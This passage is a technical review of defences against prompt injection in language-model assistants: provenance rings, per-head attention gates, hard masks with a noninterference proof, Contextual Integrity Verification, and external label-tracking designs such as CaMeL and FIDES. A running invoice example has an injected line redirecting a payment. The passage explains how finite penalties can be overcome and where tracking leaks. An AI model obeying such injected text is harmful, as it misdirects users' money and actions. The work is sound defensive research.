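The second stage teaches the model to ignore injections. Zhang and colleagues took task descriptions from the SEP benchmark, had Claude write new passages and reference answers for them, and inserted test instructions using nine styles of attack. Each attacked example has a clean version with the same correct answer. With some general examples added, the dataset has 60,200 items, of which 24,079 contain an injection.

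Without the first stage, Llama-3-8B resisted injections about as well, but its answers to general requests were much worse. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's answers 28.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% after both stages.

To isolate the effect of the architecture, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on the same data without rings. On held-out items built like the training data, both versions obeyed fewer than 1% of injections, and on Mistral-7B the version without rings did slightly better. The differences appeared on three test sets unlike the training data. PI-Attack has 8,256 items, mostly short classification tasks such as spotting spam. DataSentinel has 178 items of a similar kind, and Math-Tutor has 3,800 mathematics problems. In this table of attack success rates, the first figure is for fine-tuning alone and the second for fine-tuning with the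 ring architecture:

| Model | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.90% → 0.05% | 6.90% → 0% | 0.06% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.32% → 0.03% | 8.62% → 0% | 0.33% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.74% → 0% | 10.34% → 0% | 0.11% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.77% → 0.03% | 5.17% → 0% | 1.50% → 0% |

PI-Attack provides most of the evidence. Math-Tutor left little room for improvement. The DataSentinel percentages all fit a total of 58 attacked items, so the 8.62% for Llama-3-8B is probably five successes. A model with a true attack success rate of 5% would show no successes in 58 attempts about one time in twenty. But a drop from 17.77% to 0.03% on thousands of items isn't chance, and the two versions of Mistral had the same training data.

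### Where the label begins and ends

The table's results depend on which tokens had the untrusted label. In the second training stage, only the injected words are in ring 3. The surrounding passage, which the model needs for its task, is in ring 2 as permitted content. An invoice labelled this way would have the supplier's name, account and amount in ring 2 and only the injected line in ring 3.

The three-token invoice example shows how much this matters. Suppose the table divides the weight of ring 3 tokens by ten. These are the results if the application labels only the injected line, and if it labels the whole invoice:

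| | User's request | Supplier's line | Injected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Only the injected line in ring 3 | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| Whole invoice in ring 3 | 50% | 14% | 37% |

With only the injected line in ring 3, the supplier's line dominates, as it should. With the whole invoice in ring 3, the user's request gains weight, but the injected line still gets 2.7 times as much weight as the supplier's. Both lines get the same penalty because they came from the same file, so the ratio of their weights can't change.

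The held-out items use the same labelling as the training data. Zhang and colleagues don't state which tokens they put in ring 3 for the other three test sets. The best clue is a further experiment with jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw a harmful reply from a model. They put the jailbreak text in ring 3, "as ordinary prompt injections", and the harmless task in other rings. This suggests ring 3 contained only the attack in the earlier tests too.

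If only the injection was in ring 3, the near-zero attack success rates assume a labeller that has already found it. An application with such a labeller wouldn't need a new architecture, because it could delete the ring 3 text before calling the model. If the whole passage was in ring 3, the rates could be low because the model hardly used the passage. Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out, because they report only attack success on these sets and not how many tasks the model still got right. Either way, the experiments don't show whether the model can use a document while ignoring the instructions in it.

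For real applications, they suggest a simple policy of putting all external content in ring 3 unless the application has a structural reason to trust it. They acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content in that ring just as it suppresses an injection. To address this, they propose dividing the rings more finely, for example by giving trusted and untrusted documents separate rings. Their test of general usefulness doesn't measure the effect of suppressing legitimate content, because it uses 805 open-ended requests rather than tasks that depend on an untrusted document.

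Applications sometimes have more information about a text's origin than which file it came from. A shopping site stores the seller's description and the customers' reviews in different database fields, so it could label them separately. But if a user asks what customers think of a kettle, the assistant has to read the reviews, and an instruction planted in a review would be in the same field as the opinions.

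### A gate for every head

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the penalty across attention heads instead of using one penalty for the whole model. Earlier research found that some heads copy text from earlier in the input, while others are involved in following instructions. If the heads involved in following instructions couldn't attend to untrusted text but the others could, a model might use the facts in an invoice without following any instructions in it.

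Their method sorts tokens into three channels. The trusted channel contains the operator's and user's text and the model's own output, and the untrusted channel contains tool results and other data. The third is for template tokens, the markers that the chat format inserts. Each head has its own three-by-three table of learned numbers $g$, again with a row for the reading position and a column for the token it reads from. The head adds a term to each score,

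$$s_{ij} + \log \sigma(g_{c_i,\,c_j}),$$

where $c_i$ is the channel of token $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Adding $\log\sigma(g)$ to a score multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by $\sigma(g)$, so $\sigma(g)$ works as a gate. At 1 it leaves the weight as it was, and near 0 it nearly closes.

Only the ratios between gates matter, because softmax cancels any factor that all tokens share. Every gate starts at 0.731, so before training the gates don't change the model's behaviour. Although no gate can exceed 1, a head can shift attention towards untrusted text by lowering its gate for trusted text.

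Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the method trains $80 \times 64 \times 9 = 46{,}080$ parameters and leaves the model's own weights frozen. SecAlign's preference training adjusts 349 million parameters on the same model. Shilov and colleagues use the same kind of training data as SecAlign, where each example has an injected instruction somewhere in the data field. They label the whole field as untrusted, including the legitimate data, so the labels don't show where the attack is. This makes the test more realistic than labeling only the injected words.

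Because the method trains so few numbers, it can also do less damage to the model. Shilov and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with five worked examples before each question and everything labelled as trusted. Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3%, the gated version 54.8% and the SecAlign version 16.1%. The SecAlign model had often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. It scored 54.0% when each example was a separate turn of the conversation, so it had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to handle the original prompt format.

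### Which heads close and which open

For each head, Shilov and colleagues compared the two gates that apply when a trusted position reads:

$$\Delta = \log\sigma(g_{\text{trusted},\,\text{trusted}}) - \log\sigma(g_{\text{trusted},\,\text{untrusted}}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means training moved the head's attention away from untrusted text. Most heads in both models, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had positive values, but a minority had shifted towards untrusted text. In Llama, the largest shifts were in layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80, and the first ten layers changed little. In GPT-OSS, the shifts were spread more evenly across layers.

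They suspected that the heads that open towards untrusted text help the model notice injections. To test this, they gave GPT-OSS-20B emails containing planted orders to send a message. The model had to summarise the emails and flag any such order. They ran it with all the gates, with only those that reduce attention to untrusted text, and with only those that increase it:

| Gates in use | Obeyed the planted order | Flagged it |
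|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The flagging rates support the idea. The model flagged about two and a half times as many injections with only the opening gates as it did without gates. This is better evidence than a correlation between gate values and behaviour, because the researchers switched the gates on and off in the same model. The model rarely obeyed the injected orders in any condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about resistance.

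But the complete defence flagged only 3.11% of the planted orders, fewer than the model without gates. The closing gates evidently have more effect than the opening ones. Someone who asks an assistant to pay an invoice would presumably want to know that the invoice contains an order to pay a stranger, and a model that attends less to that line is less likely to mention it. The training objective rewarded the model for following the user's instruction, not for reporting an attack. Rewarding warnings during training might produce different gates.

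To check whether separate gates for each head are worthwhile, Shilov and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B with the same fixed gate for untrusted text in every head and layer, in place of the learned gates. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. A setting that cut the weight of untrusted text to about a tenth held attack success to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of its tasks while under attack. With learned gates, attack success was 1.1% and the model completed 59.6%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing which heads to close. But the comparison doesn't directly test the shared table in the Provenance-Aware Transformer, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the rest of the model to work with that table.

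The gates need an explicit score for each pair of tokens, so they don't work in models with linear attention, a variant that requires less computation and never produces such scores. Shilov and colleagues also note that some tasks require an assistant to follow external instructions, such as those for installing a program. The gates provide no way to tell when that is appropriate.

### What a finite penalty allows

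Take a head that reads two tokens, one trusted and one untrusted, with equal scores. Without gates, each has half the weight. With a gate of 1 for the trusted token and 0.1 for the untrusted one, the weights are

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.91 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.09.$$

If the untrusted token's score is now higher by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, its weight before normalisation is multiplied by ten. This exactly cancels the gate, so each token again gets half the weight. If its score is higher still, the untrusted token gets the larger share. In the invoice example, the injected token's score was already 2 points above the user's.

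The attacker can't change the gate, but the attention score depends on the untrusted token's key vector, which depends on the words the attacker chose. Text whose keys match the head's query closely enough can offset the penalty. Such text is easier to find for some models than for others, and training can make it harder to find.

An attacker can also offset the gate by writing more text. Ten untrusted tokens with gates of 0.1 have the same combined weight as one trusted token with an equal score. For a request of 50 tokens and a web page of 5,000, all with equal scores, a gate of 0.1 leaves the request with only 9% of the attention. Giving the request 90% would require a gate of about 0.001, which is a penalty of 6.8 on the score of each token in the page. A page ten times as long would need a penalty of 9.1. Real heads concentrate on a few tokens, so the shares are usually less extreme,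 but they still depend on length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) calculates that the score gap needed to keep attention on a fixed set of tokens grows with the logarithm of the length.

The second paper studies $\alpha$-entmax, an alternative to softmax that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores are far enough below the best ones. This helps with long inputs, but the zero depends on the scores, so an untrusted token with a high enough score would still get a positive weight.

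A soft bias therefore doesn't guarantee noninterference. As long as the penalty is finite, untrusted tokens keep a positive weight, and changing them changes the sum that the reading position receives. The table that Zhang and colleagues describe as an architectural guarantee has finite entries that training can change. Once a trusted position has taken in a little of the invoice, later layers also treat that position as trusted text and apply no penalty to it.

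With a large enough penalty, the computer would round the attention weight of untrusted tokens to zero. This would stop the leak at the positions where the penalty applies, but those positions could no longer receive the amount on the invoice either.

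## The case for cutting the forbidden attention paths completely

An attacker can overcome a finite penalty with text whose attention scores are high enough, but a hard mask sets the score to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the reading position gives the masked token a weight of exactly zero, whatever the token is. The argument for hard masks is that a guarantee has to hold for any wording, and only a weight of zero is independent of the wording.

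Pant and colleagues explain why training can't supply such a guarantee. They ask only that a model's decisions stay the same when an attacker re-encodes the same content, for example in another alphabet or with a meaningless suffix. Training covers only finitely many of the endless variants of any text, so good behaviour on those proves nothing about the rest unless the architecture rules out a difference. A trained model might still handle every variant correctly, but training can't prove that it does. Pant and colleagues name *ASIDE* as an early example of the separation they want, which seems mistaken because rotated tokens still enter the attention sums with positive weights.

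Hard masks are already common, since every decoder uses one to stop positions from attending to later ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another, which Meta used in training to stop tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. This mask made little difference in standard pre-training but was important for training on very long sequences. Training evidently still works with large cuts to attention, at least between unrelated documents.

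### The masking theorem

The set $P$ contains the positions that need protection and every position they may read, directly or through other positions. By the theorem, if $P$ contains no untrusted position, the untrusted text has no effect on the hidden states in $P$.

More exactly, take two inputs of the same length that have the same tokens at every position in $P$ and any tokens elsewhere. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ and $\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden states at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ in the two runs. Then

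$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every } i \in P \text{ and every layer } \ell.$$

The proof is by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, a hidden state depends only on its token and position, which are the same in both runs.

Now suppose the states in $P$ are equal after layer $\ell$. In the next layer, a position $i$ in $P$ receives

$$\sum_{j \in R(i)} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \in R(i)} e^{s_{iu}}}\; W_v h_j^{(\ell)},$$

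where $R(i)$ is the set of positions that $i$ may read. All of these are in $P$, because of how we built $P$. Every query, key and value in the formula therefore comes from a state that is equal in the two runs, so the sums are equal too. The residual addition, the rescaling and the feed-forward network each work on one position at a time and can't introduce a difference. The states in $P$ are equal after layer $\ell + 1$, which completes the proof.

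A hard mask removes a token from the softmax's denominator as well as its numerator. This closes the implicit flow in the three-token invoice example, where the injected token took weight away from the supplier's line. With the mask, the other two tokens always have weights of 27% and 73%, even if the attacker finds a token with a score of 50.

The proof uses no property of the matrices, so the theorem holds for any trained model and for an attacker who knows every weight. It also extends to generated text. If all positions of the reply are in $P$, the first token has the same probabilities in both runs. Once the software has appended the same token to both inputs, the second token also has the same probabilities in both runs, and so on through the reply.

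Ordered trust labels remove the need to trace paths by hand, which would be tedious in a long conversation. If each position may read only positions at least as trusted as itself, then anything it can reach through a chain of reads is also at least as trusted, so $P$ can't contain anything less trusted. This is the Biba model's integrity rule applied to attention.

### What has to be true of the software

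The mask must cover every head in every layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. If even one of them can attend to the invoice from a protected position, the residual connection carries the information it picks up into all later layers.

Cutting the paths completely also requires attention to be the only operation that moves information between positions, which isn't the case in many recent models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, used a hybrid Qwen model that has full attention only at every fourth layer, from layer 3 to layer 39. In hybrids of this kind, the other layers pass along a running state that each new token updates. Like the learned gates, these layers have no attention scores for a mask to act on, so information from untrusted text can still reach later positions through the state.

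Exact equality also depends on deterministic computation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the software adds the same numbers in a different order on the second run, the hidden states may differ even though no information has crossed the mask.

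The inputs must have equal length because an invoice's length changes the position of every token after it, even when the invoice is masked. An attacker who can choose any length from 1 to 1,024 tokens can convey at most 10 bits this way, far too few for an account number. But even this leak breaks noninterference, unless the application numbers the positions so that the answer always starts at the same place.

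When the conditions hold, the theorem's prediction can be checked on real systems. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) blocked attention out of a marked span in ten models and found that all other activations stayed bit-identical.

Cutting the attention paths does not make the labels correct. If a user copies the invoice into the chat, the application will probably label it as the user's own words, so the mask will protect the injected line along with the request.

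### Four positions

Suppose the invoice is on a web page and each part of the input takes up a single position. Position 1 is the operator's system prompt, position 2 is the user's "pay it", position 3 is the web page, and position 4 is where the model produces its answer.

Positions 1 and 2 come before the web page, so the causal mask of an ordinary decoder already protects them. In the theorem's terms, $P$ is {1, 2}.

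Injections still work even though the user's request is perfectly preserved, because the model chooses the payee at position 4, which attends directly to position 3 as well as to the request. *Attention Tracker* (2024) observed this in real models by measuring attention from the last input token, just before the model produced its first output token. In certain heads, that token attended strongly to the user's instruction on normal inputs, but its attention shifted to the injected instruction on attacked inputs. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* repeated the procedure with 30 ordinary sentences and 30 injections, and selected 19 such heads in the Qwen model and 12 in a Gemma model.

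The obvious remedy is to stop position 4 from attending to position 3. This removes the only path from the web page to the answer, so the protected set becomes {1, 2, 4} and no wording on the page can redirect the payment. But the mask also blocks the invoice amount, so the assistant would order the same payment for an invoice of €40 as for one of €4,000. Training can't repair this, because the theorem holds for every set of weights.

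If the user writes again after the assistant has fetched the page, masking the page only from the answer leaves open the indirect path that Zhang and colleagues tried to limit with their second penalty:

$$\text{web} \rightarrow \text{user} \rightarrow \text{answer}.$$

Information from the page can reach the answer indirectly in two layers. If the user's position puts 20% of its attention on the page in layer 1, and the answer puts 50% of its attention on the user's position in layer 2, about a tenth of the page's contribution reaches the answer, ignoring the matrices that transform it on the way. So the mask has to cover the user's position too. With 32 layers, such a path can have up to 32 steps, and it can pass through any text that the assistant wrote after reading the page.

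Pant and colleagues write that a model whose decision-making positions paid no attention to untrusted text would be "functionally useless". That is accurate for an assistant that has to read untrusted text such as an invoice, but too strong for one that can still answer questions from the user's words and its own training.

Shilov and colleagues came close to a complete cut when they tested uniform penalties on GPT-OSS-20B. Their strongest setting reduced the weight of untrusted tokens, before normalisation, to about a twenty-eighth in every head and layer. Attack success fell below 0.4% on both of their main agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but under attack the model completed only 22.6% of AgentDojo tasks and 2.7% of AgentDyn tasks. A much milder penalty, which cut the weight to about a quarter, left those completion rates at 60.8% and 50.5%. With a true hard mask, the model would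 have to guess to complete any task that depends on a tool's output.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), a system that adds a hard mask to existing models without retraining them. CIV gives every token a trust score based on its source. In Gupta's examples, the system prompt has a score of 100, the user 80 and web content 20, with tools and documents in between.

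For each token, the server also computes a signature from the token, its trust score, its position and a secret key. If anyone changes one of these later, the signature no longer matches and the server aborts the request. The score and signature take up 33 bytes per token, or about 1 MB for an input of 32,768 tokens. An attacker who can only write text can't forge the label. The signature doesn't prove that the label was right to begin with, and Gupta's threat model already excludes attackers who can tamper with the server's software or memory. The signature would be more useful if labels had to travel between machines.

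CIV applies the mask in all heads before softmax. An optional gate also weakens each layer's update at positions that cannot attend to more trusted text. Gupta says the gate improves stability but isn't needed for security.

Gupta tested CIV on Llama-3-8B with 100 hand-checked attacks from ten families and 246 more from an earlier survey. Without a defence, 54% of the first set and 48% of the second succeeded. Three existing filters reduced the success rates to between 16% and 28%, and CIV reduced them to 0% on both sets. On ten harmless tasks, including mathematics, translation and coding, 93.1% of the output tokens matched the original model's. With CIV, a query took about 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4, which Gupta attributes to unoptimised code.

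These are strong results for a method that needs no training. Zero successes in 346 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 1%, but Gupta's case rests on a theorem: if position $p$ is less trusted than position $q$, the final hidden state at $q$ does not depend on the token at $p$. The induction above proves this for the right mask.

### The direction of the mask

The mask that Gupta prints is a different one. It sets the score of position $i$ for position $j$ to minus infinity when

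$$T_i < T_j,$$

where $T$ is the trust score. Position $i$ is the one that reads, so this rule stops less trusted positions from reading more trusted ones. The web page can't read the system prompt, but nothing stops the user's position from reading an earlier web page. The theorem needs the opposite rule, with the score at minus infinity when $T_i > T_j$.

The proof contains the same reversal. For a less trusted $p$ and a more trusted $q$, the mask makes the weight $\alpha_{pq}$ zero, and the proof's conclusion is that nothing flows from $p$ to $q$. But $\alpha_{pq}$ is the weight $p$ gives to $q$. Information flows from $p$ to $q$ through $\alpha_{qp}$, which the printed mask leaves positive.

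This may be more than a slip of notation. Gupta has two goals, to keep untrusted text from influencing trusted states and to keep trusted secrets out of less trusted outputs. The printed mask is a secrecy rule, which suits the second goal. Enforcing both goals with one trust score would forbid reading in both directions, the conflict Ray warns about in lecture notes when a single label serves both secrecy and integrity. Gupta's description of the optional gate also assumes that less trusted tokens can't read more trusted ones. But the caption of the mask diagram describes the direction the theorem needs, if rows are readers, as is usual. Gupta has released the code, which may follow either rule.

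Correcting the direction doesn't rescue the defence, because of how CIV labels generated tokens. Each one takes the lowest trust score seen so far, so an answer that follows a web page has a score of 20. Here is what each of the four positions may read, apart from itself:

| Reading position (trust) | Ordinary decoder | Mask as printed | Mask the theorem needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System (100) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
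| User (80) | system | nothing | system |
| Web (20) | system, user | nothing | system, user |
| Answer (20) | system, user, web | web | system, user, web |

With the printed mask, the answer's tokens can attend to the web page but not to the user's request or the operator's instructions. The web page's tokens can't attend to those either, so the page can't pass them on to the answer. The assistant could read the invoice but not the instructions for handling it, and an injected order would be the only instruction it could find.

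The corrected mask has the opposite problem, because it permits exactly the same attention as an ordinary decoder. Without the optional gate, the injection would work just as it does with no defence. The theorem would be true, but its guarantee would cover only the system and user positions, which the causal mask already protects.

Neither version of the mask explains the reported results. In a test with only a system prompt and a user's message, the printed mask would hide the system prompt from the answer. That could explain why attacks that try to extract the system prompt failed, but a user's request for harmful content would still get through. The corrected mask would leave the attack success rate at about 54%. The 93.1% similarity doesn't help decide between them, since tasks such as translation and arithmetic may depend very little on the system prompt, and Gupta doesn't say that any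 of the ten tasks required the model to read an untrusted document.

One of Gupta's control experiments is also puzzling, because removing the signatures raised attack success from 0% to 7.1%. The attacks are pieces of text, and text can't alter a label stored outside it. Removing the signatures should therefore make no difference unless the tester also forged labels, and Gupta doesn't mention any forgery.

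Gupta also reports replacing the model's 20 decoder layers with patched ones, but according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 8B model has 32. This discrepancy doesn't matter if 20 is a misprint, but if 12 layers kept their ordinary attention, they could pass information along the forbidden paths, and the theorem wouldn't apply even with the correct mask.

### The trust level of an answer

Someone could repair CIV by correcting the mask and giving the answer the user's trust score of 80. The answer's tokens could then attend to the system prompt and the user's request but not the web page. This would stop the injection, but it would also stop the assistant from reading the invoice.

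No choice of scores would let the answer use the amount while hiding the injected line, because the mask separates tokens by source and both come from the same web page. If the answer's score is above the page's, the mask hides the whole page. If it is equal or lower, the answer can attend to the whole page, including the injected line. Gupta acknowledges that attacks between texts at the same trust level are out of scope and suggests finer levels, but an application could put the injected line on its own level only if it had already found the attack.

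Complete cuts are much more useful for secrecy, where the forbidden text should have no influence at all. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) defines noninterference for an assistant that draws on a company's documents. If two collections differ only in documents that a group of users may not open, the assistant must give the group the same answers, with the same probabilities, from both. Removing those documents doesn't deprive these users of anything they were entitled to.

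The same approach works for training data. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, confined the influence of each security domain's data to one module of a transformer. Only the modules a user is allowed to access are active when that user runs the model. The researchers report a performance overhead of 1.9%. Accuracy rose by 38% on text and by 44% to 62% on code, because the model could learn from restricted data that its developers would otherwise have left out. However, this method separates sources only in the training data, not in the prompt.

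A hard mask could protect part of the answer in the invoice example. Suppose the assistant fills in a form with a payee and an amount. The application masks the invoice from the positions that produce the payee, so they can attend only to the system prompt, the user's request and a stored list of suppliers. The positions that produce the amount can attend to everything. By the theorem, a line injected into the invoice can't change the payee, and the assistant can still find the amount.

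The payee has to come first on the form. If the assistant writes the amount first, the payee's positions can read that number, which came from the invoice, so the invoice can again influence the payee indirectly. The user's request also has to identify the supplier, because the invoice no longer can. The injected line can still change the amount from €40 to €4,000, since the assistant reads both figures from the same page.

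This design requires the application to specify, before the model starts writing, which parts of the answer may depend on which sources. That is feasible for a payment form but not for a summary or a chain of reasoning, where every sentence may draw on the page. An application that can specify this doesn't need a modified transformer, because it can choose the payee in a separate model call that never receives the invoice.

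## The case for keeping the labels outside the model

Several research groups have built assistants that divide the work between separate model calls and leave the transformer unchanged. They assume that the model's output may depend on everything it has read, and they don't try to find out how. They attach the labels to messages, files and variables, and ordinary software passes the labels along and checks them before the assistant acts. This works with any model, even one that a developer can reach only over the internet, because it needs no access to the weights or attention scores.

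### One label for the whole conversation

The simplest version applies Denning's join to every model call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each conversation a single label, which starts as trusted. When a message with label $\ell_m$ arrives, the software changes the conversation's label from $\ell$ to $\ell \oplus \ell_m$, and everything the model writes next gets the new label. Before an action with real consequences, such as a payment, the software checks that the label is still trusted. This is what happens with the invoice:

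| Step | Label of this step | Conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to pay the invoice | trusted | trusted |
| The model calls the tool that reads files | trusted | trusted |
| The tool returns the invoice | untrusted | untrusted |
| The model orders the payment | untrusted | the software blocks the payment |

The rule is sound whatever the model does. A payment order can have a trusted label only if the model had read nothing untrusted when it wrote the order, so no outsider can have influenced it. But the software also blocks legitimate payments, because once the model has read something untrusted, everything it writes later in the conversation is labeled untrusted. If the user next asks the assistant to pay the rent, the software blocks that payment too, because the invoice is still part of the conversation.

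One remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. The designs in this section keep the join of all the input labels and change which inputs each model call receives.

### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant between two models. The "privileged" model, or planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. The "quarantined" model, or reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that stores untrusted text in variables and tells the planner only their names. With the invoice, it works like this:

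1. The planner asks for the file, and the controller stores the text as `VAR1`.
2. The planner asks the reader for the account number and the amount in `VAR1`. The controller stores the answers as `VAR2` and `VAR3`.
3. The planner orders a payment of `VAR3` to `VAR2`, and the controller fills in the values.

An injected line can no longer add a step to this plan. If the invoice contains an instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't send email. The plan also satisfies the noninterference equation exactly, because the planner's input is the same for every invoice.

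Willison makes one exception by letting the planner see an answer from the reader if the controller can confirm that it is one of a fixed set of categories. He still called the whole design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the design in 2025. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly uses the reader to extract the address, but an instruction in the notes causes the reader to return the attacker's address instead. The document goes to the wrong person even though the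 plan is unchanged. In the same way, `VAR2` could contain the stranger's account number.

### A program that records its sources

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. The planner translates the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
payee   = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
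amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", invoice)
send_money(recipient=payee, amount=amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. Here `payee` came from `invoice`, which an outsider wrote, so `payee` is untrusted. Each tool has a policy, which the interpreter checks before running the tool. In Willison's account, if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses, the assistant may send an email without asking the user. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the message.

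With a similar policy for payments, the real supplier's account would be on the user's list, so the payment would go through. If the injected line had changed the account to one not on the list, the system would ask the user to approve the payment. The amount would need its own policy.

### Hidden variables and narrow answers

CaMeL's planner writes the program before the invoice is read, whereas FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time. FIDES keeps the single label for the conversation but tries to prevent that label from changing. When a tool returns data whose label would make the conversation untrusted, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a reader without tools. It can also inspect the contents, but doing so makes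 the whole conversation untrusted.

FIDES stores the invoice in one variable and the reader's answers about the account and the amount in two others. The planner then calls the payment tool with the names of those two variables. The conversation is still trusted, so the call has a trusted label, but both arguments have untrusted labels.

Whether the payment goes through depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues' general rule for consequential actions would block it, because the rule requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted. Their experiments used a weaker rule for payments that checks only the call, so the payment goes through to whatever account the reader returned. This protects the user from a line that contains an instruction to make an extra payment, because the planner never receives that line, but not from one that causes the reader to return the stranger's account.

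FIDES also lets the planner specify the type of answer the reader can give, which could help here. The software then prevents the reader from producing any other type. Costa and colleagues add these types to the labels and order them by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted answer if its type is narrow enough, which is a form of endorsement.

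Suppose the user has eight suppliers and the reader has to choose one of them. Its answer carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the injected line could at worst get the wrong supplier paid, because the stranger isn't on the list. The amount is harder to restrict, since a field that allows every legitimate amount also allows many wrong ones.

Willison describes a design that relies entirely on narrow answers. In his example, an assistant finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant, and the software then sends the relevant files. An attacker who controls a file can affect whether that file goes to accounting but nothing else, because the answer is only a yes or no.

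### What the designers have proved

The CaMeL paper gives no soundness theorem and leaves formalising the system to future work. The design is still a strong argument for the system's security, because the planner writes the program from the user's request alone. But individual values are protected only if the interpreter tracks every information flow, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies flows that it misses.

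In the 1970s, Fenton described an implicit flow that an interpreter tracking secrecy labels can miss. Suppose a program sets two flags, `tmp` and `rich`, to true. If the user's secret bank balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false. If `rich` is true, it then sends an email. When the balance is high, the program never assigns a new value to `rich`, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. The program sends the email, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

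Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter. Each attempt can reveal one bit by showing whether the policy blocked it. Twenty bits would determine any balance below a million euros to the nearest euro. A third flaw is that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text makes the result trusted.

Someone who controls only an invoice can't easily use the first two leaks, because the planner writes the program before the invoice comes in. However, CaMeL returns error messages to the planner after a failed attempt. It censors them first, but nobody has proved that the censoring is sufficient.

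For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. The function $g$ describes how one possible sequence of the assistant's steps changes the stored data. If two sets of stored data $d_1$ and $d_2$ have the same public part, then so do $g(d_1)$ and $g(d_2)$. That sequence of steps therefore can't copy secret values into public places.

But the property holds the sequence fixed, and secret data may affect which sequence the assistant chooses. Full noninterference would cover this choice too, but Costa and colleagues decided against it because it would in effect forbid any public action after the assistant used a tool that might read secrets. Their proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, that the labels are correct, and that the user, the model and the tools are trustworthy.

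### Noninterference for programs that call models

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger result for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language with built-in operations for sending a prompt to a model, copying a conversation and clearing it. Every value and every conversation has a label. The language also keeps a label for the current branch of the program, like the program counter's tag in Fenton's machine. If a program in a secret branch tries to add a message to a public conversation, the run stops before the message is added, which closes the leak through `tmp` and `rich`.

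The theorem compares two runs that differ only in data an observer isn't meant to depend on. In the invoice example, the runs have different invoices and the observer sees only results with a trusted label. Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of result $q$ in the two runs. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than one, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a third set $\omega$, adding up to at most one, with

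$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

This limits how far apart the two runs can be. If $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2}.$$

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the probabilities are equal, as noninterference requires. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one invoice and 4% with the other, the probabilities differ by at most three percentage points. A run that a label check stops counts as unfinished, so the bound is too loose to tell us much about an assistant whose checks stop half its runs.

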